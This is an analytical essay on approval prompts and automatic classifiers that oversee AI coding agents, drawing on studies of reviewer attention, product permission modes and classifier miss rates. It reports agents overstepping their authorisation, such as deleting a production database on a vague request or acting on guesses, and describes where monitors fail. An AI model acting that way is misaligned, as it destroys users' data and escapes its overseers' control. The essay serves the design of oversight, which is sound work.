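| 50% | under $400 | $400 to $5,500 | over $5,500 |
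| 14% | under $1,500 | $1,500 to $3,200 | over $3,200 |
| 5% | under $3,000 | never | over $3,000 |

The value of approval prompts depends heavily on how often real reviewers catch mistakes. Asking for approval is the best choice for a wide range of actions when the reviewer is attentive. If the reviewer is very inattentive, the deployer should always either let the agent act without approval or block the action.

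### What a high approval rate shows

In its March 2026 post on auto mode, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic reported a rate of 97% and said that such a high rate suggests many users approve prompts without reviewing each command.

That may be true, but the approval rate alone doesn't show it. If 99% of the proposed actions are fine, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them. When mistakes are this rare, the rate barely depends on how attentive the reviewer is. Suppose reviewers also refuse 3% of the good actions, perhaps because they have changed their minds. A reviewer who catches every mistake will then approve about 96% of all actions, and one who catches none will approve about 97%.

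*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample of real work. It also denied 90.3% of test cases in which an agent went too far, so it was not approving requests indiscriminately.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may well read plans more carefully. But rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for changes to it, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

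### How often reviewers catch a dangerous command

A better test is to show people a command they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured.

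Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to each prompt as the number grows. But some of the drop may have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

These figures are the best available estimate of *d*, but the true value for a deployer's own staff could be higher or lower. The testers worked in a practice environment with little to lose, and an engineer would probably take more care with a live database. But the commands in the study were clearly dangerous, while a deletion that comes from a misreading is harder to catch because it often looks like what the user asked for. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain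 why it was replacing prompts with automatic checks.

People are much better at catching threats when they expect them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Players caught about two-thirds of the threats, but they knew to look for them, and about 34% of the commands were threats. At work, nearly every approval request is harmless, so a reviewer has little reason to stay alert.

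Most of the threats in the game were attacks, but some of the results also apply to honest mistakes. Players missed only 11.7% of blatantly destructive commands, such as one that deletes the whole disk. They most often missed `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. Its name sounds routine, but it runs a script stored in the project, and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. The log just above the prompt showed what the script did, but apparently most players didn't read it. A deployer should therefore put the important facts in the prompt itself.

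Players also refused many harmless commands. For example, 45% refused to let the agent clear out old build files. If engineers refused correct actions that often, and each refusal cost $30 as assumed above, refusals would cost about $13 per prompt, more than the $10 the prompt saves in the first example. The game probably exaggerates this problem, because its players had good reason to be suspicious.

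What reviewers catch depends on their expertise as well as their attention. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that approval prompts were workable in Claude Code because its typical user is a developer who can read shell commands. Many users of Claude Cowork, a similar product for general office work, can't. Anthropic concluded that administrators should set a fixed boundary when the typical user lacks the expertise to approve exceptions.

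Long use of AI systems may also weaken the skills that oversight requires, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They also argue that developers leave most of the work of oversight to users without giving them the means to do it. This is a position paper, not an experiment, but if they are right, a deployer can't assume that *d* will stay the same as when the agent was new.

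### How users respond to prompts

Users who tire of prompts often turn them off. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover every program in Python or a similar language, and such a program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found a similar habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". A deployer who asks too often may therefore get less protection than one who asks only about serious actions.

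Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

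Watching an agent and interrupting it when necessary seems a reasonable way to supervise work that can be undone. A user who sees the agent editing the wrong file can stop it and restore the file. Watching does little to prevent an action that takes effect immediately. Someone watching the agent that deleted the PocketOS database would have had to stop it before a single request went through. Watching also gets harder as agents work for longer. The longest one in a thousand turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, to over 45 minutes.

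### What current products allow, ask about and refuse

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Google's *Manage agent permissions* describe the settings of three widely available coding agents. The table covers the main settings.

| Product and setting | Runs without asking | Asks first | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual | Reading files, read-only commands | Most edits, other commands and network access | Whatever a deny rule covers |
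| Claude Code, accept edits | Also edits and common file commands inside the project | Most other commands and network access | Whatever a deny rule covers |
| Claude Code, auto | Whatever the automatic check allows | Whatever an "ask" rule covers | Whatever a deny rule covers or the check blocks |
| Claude Code, bypass | Nearly everything | Whatever an "ask" rule covers, deletion of critical folders | Whatever a deny rule covers |
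| Codex, standard | Reading, editing and running commands in the workspace, with no network access | Edits outside the workspace, network access, tool calls marked destructive | Whatever a "forbid" rule covers |
| Codex, read-only without prompts | Reading files | Nothing | Everything else |
| Gemini in Android Studio | Common read commands, anything the user has always allowed | Other actions the user hasn't yet approved | No permanent refusals listed |

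Auto mode is now the default for most interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude Code also has a setting for unattended runs that blocks any action that would otherwise need an approval prompt. In the rule, *d* is zero when nobody is there to answer, so the deployer has to choose between allowing and blocking the action.

None of these products permanently forbids much unless the deployer writes a rule. Claude Code comes closest with commands that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder. No mode approves these commands automatically, although Anthropic now lets users turn off the prompt in bypass mode. In auto and bypass modes, if nobody answers the terminal prompt within two minutes, it expires and the command doesn't run. That is a sensible default for any destructive action, because someone who is away from the screen hasn't agreed to it.

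OpenAI relies more on the sandbox. Codex can run commands freely in the workspace, which presumably includes deleting files there, but it can't reach the network without permission. If the database assistant ran this way, it would have to ask before contacting any remote database, whether staging or production. The workspace's `.git` folder stays read-only, which protects the code's saved history but not changes the user hasn't saved to it. The rule on destructive tools applies only to tools that their developers have marked as destructive, so a deployer should check those labels. For its own staff, OpenAI allows network connections to expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

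Google's design lets the user choose between "Allow" and "Always allow". A broad permission, such as permission to write files, covers every related tool. This reduces the number of prompts, but one "Always allow" also applies to later tasks, including those the agent misreads.

Sandboxes seem to be the most effective way to reduce approval prompts without giving up control. Anthropic reports that adding one to Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval.

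### Letting a model approve

The other 720 actions in that breakdown would each have interrupted someone, but a separate AI agent reviewed them, approving 713 and denying 7. After a denial, Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Overall, Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions with automatic review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than those with manual approval.

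Claude Code's auto mode works similarly. A quick check flags actions that might be dangerous, and a slower one then reconsiders them. In Anthropic's tests, the two checks together blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

The classifier (the model that checks actions) receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a confident but mistaken explanation can't sway its decision. It also treats the agent's guesses as unauthorised. In one example, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name. Auto mode would block this because the user never said which job. By default, it also blocks the deletion of databases and similar resources that the agent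 didn't create and the user didn't name. This rule would stop the database assistant from deleting the production database after a request to "clean up the old database".

When the classifier fails, it usually detects the danger but wrongly treats it as something the user has approved. For example, it may misread "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says it has found no change to the classifier's instructions that fixes this problem without doing more harm than good. In the product's documentation, Anthropic asks users to be specific. It says that "you can force-push" doesn't lift a block, because the user must also name the branch, and that an approval normally covers only one action.

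In the study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Among sessions from real use that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for was also less common in auto mode (2.4% of sessions) than with manual approval (6.3%). This comparison is weaker evidence, since users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

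A deployer could use both kinds of review, but adding an engineer's review to the classifier's helps less than it seems to. The classifier let through 116 of the study's dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, or about 5%. Suppose the classifier stops 89% of misreadings, so that *p* falls from 1% to 0.11%. If an engineer catches 5% of the rest and an interruption still costs $2, asking the engineer as well is worthwhile only when the loss would exceed about $35,000. Losing a production database could easily cost that much, unlike losing a staging table.

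### Asking before the work starts

An agent can interrupt the user with a clarifying question to get information it lacks, such as "Do you mean the staging copy or the production server?" It can also show an approval prompt, such as "Allow deletion of orders-main?", which relies on the user to spot a mistake that the agent may already have made. The clarifying question is easier to answer well, because the user only has to say what they want, and it comes before the agent has wasted any work.

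However, UnderSpecBench showed that agents often act on a vague request without asking for clarification. An approval prompt avoids this problem because the harness shows it for every action of a certain kind, however sure the agent is. Deployers need these prompts mainly for confident misreadings, since an agent that is sure of its reading won't ask about it.

In a sample of completed turns, Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval before acting. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It therefore seems to have some sense of when it is unsure, though it may still ask at the wrong moments. Auto mode now encourages Claude to keep working without such questions unless the user's prompt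 relies on them. That suits routine coding, but a deployer who uses auto mode for vague requests about shared systems has one less chance to catch a misreading early.

One careful review of an agent's plan can replace dozens of small approvals. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent investigates first and normally can't edit files until the user accepts its plan. To be useful, the plan has to identify exactly what the agent will change, since a step like "remove the old database" would repeat the ambiguity in the original request.

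The same applies to approval prompts. A prompt that shows only a command leaves the engineer to work out what it will do. A better one might read: "Permanently delete orders-main? This is a production database with 300 tables, last used two minutes ago." The harness should get these facts from the system itself, not from the agent. None of the studies above tested how much a clearer prompt improves *d*, but a deployer could measure this by planting a few harmless test prompts.

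### Which actions need a person

Mitchell and colleagues note that governance frameworks require people who use high-risk AI systems to keep meaningful control and make the final decisions. Deployers can't work out from such a broad duty which of an agent's several hundred actions need a prompt. Anthropic gives more specific advice, recommending that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even in auto mode. The actions that auto mode blocks by default also make a good starting list for human approval. They include deploying to production, deleting cloud storage in bulk, granting permissions and changing shared infrastructure.

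Such a list doesn't have to produce many prompts. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A deployer who asked only about those would interrupt someone about once in 125 actions. The estimate relies on a language model's classifications, and some reversible actions, such as taking a busy service offline, can still do a lot of damage. Making more actions reversible lowers *L*, which shortens the list further.

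The person who approves an action has to know what the user meant, as with requests for extra permissions. For the database assistant, that person is the engineer who typed the instruction, not a colleague who is on call.
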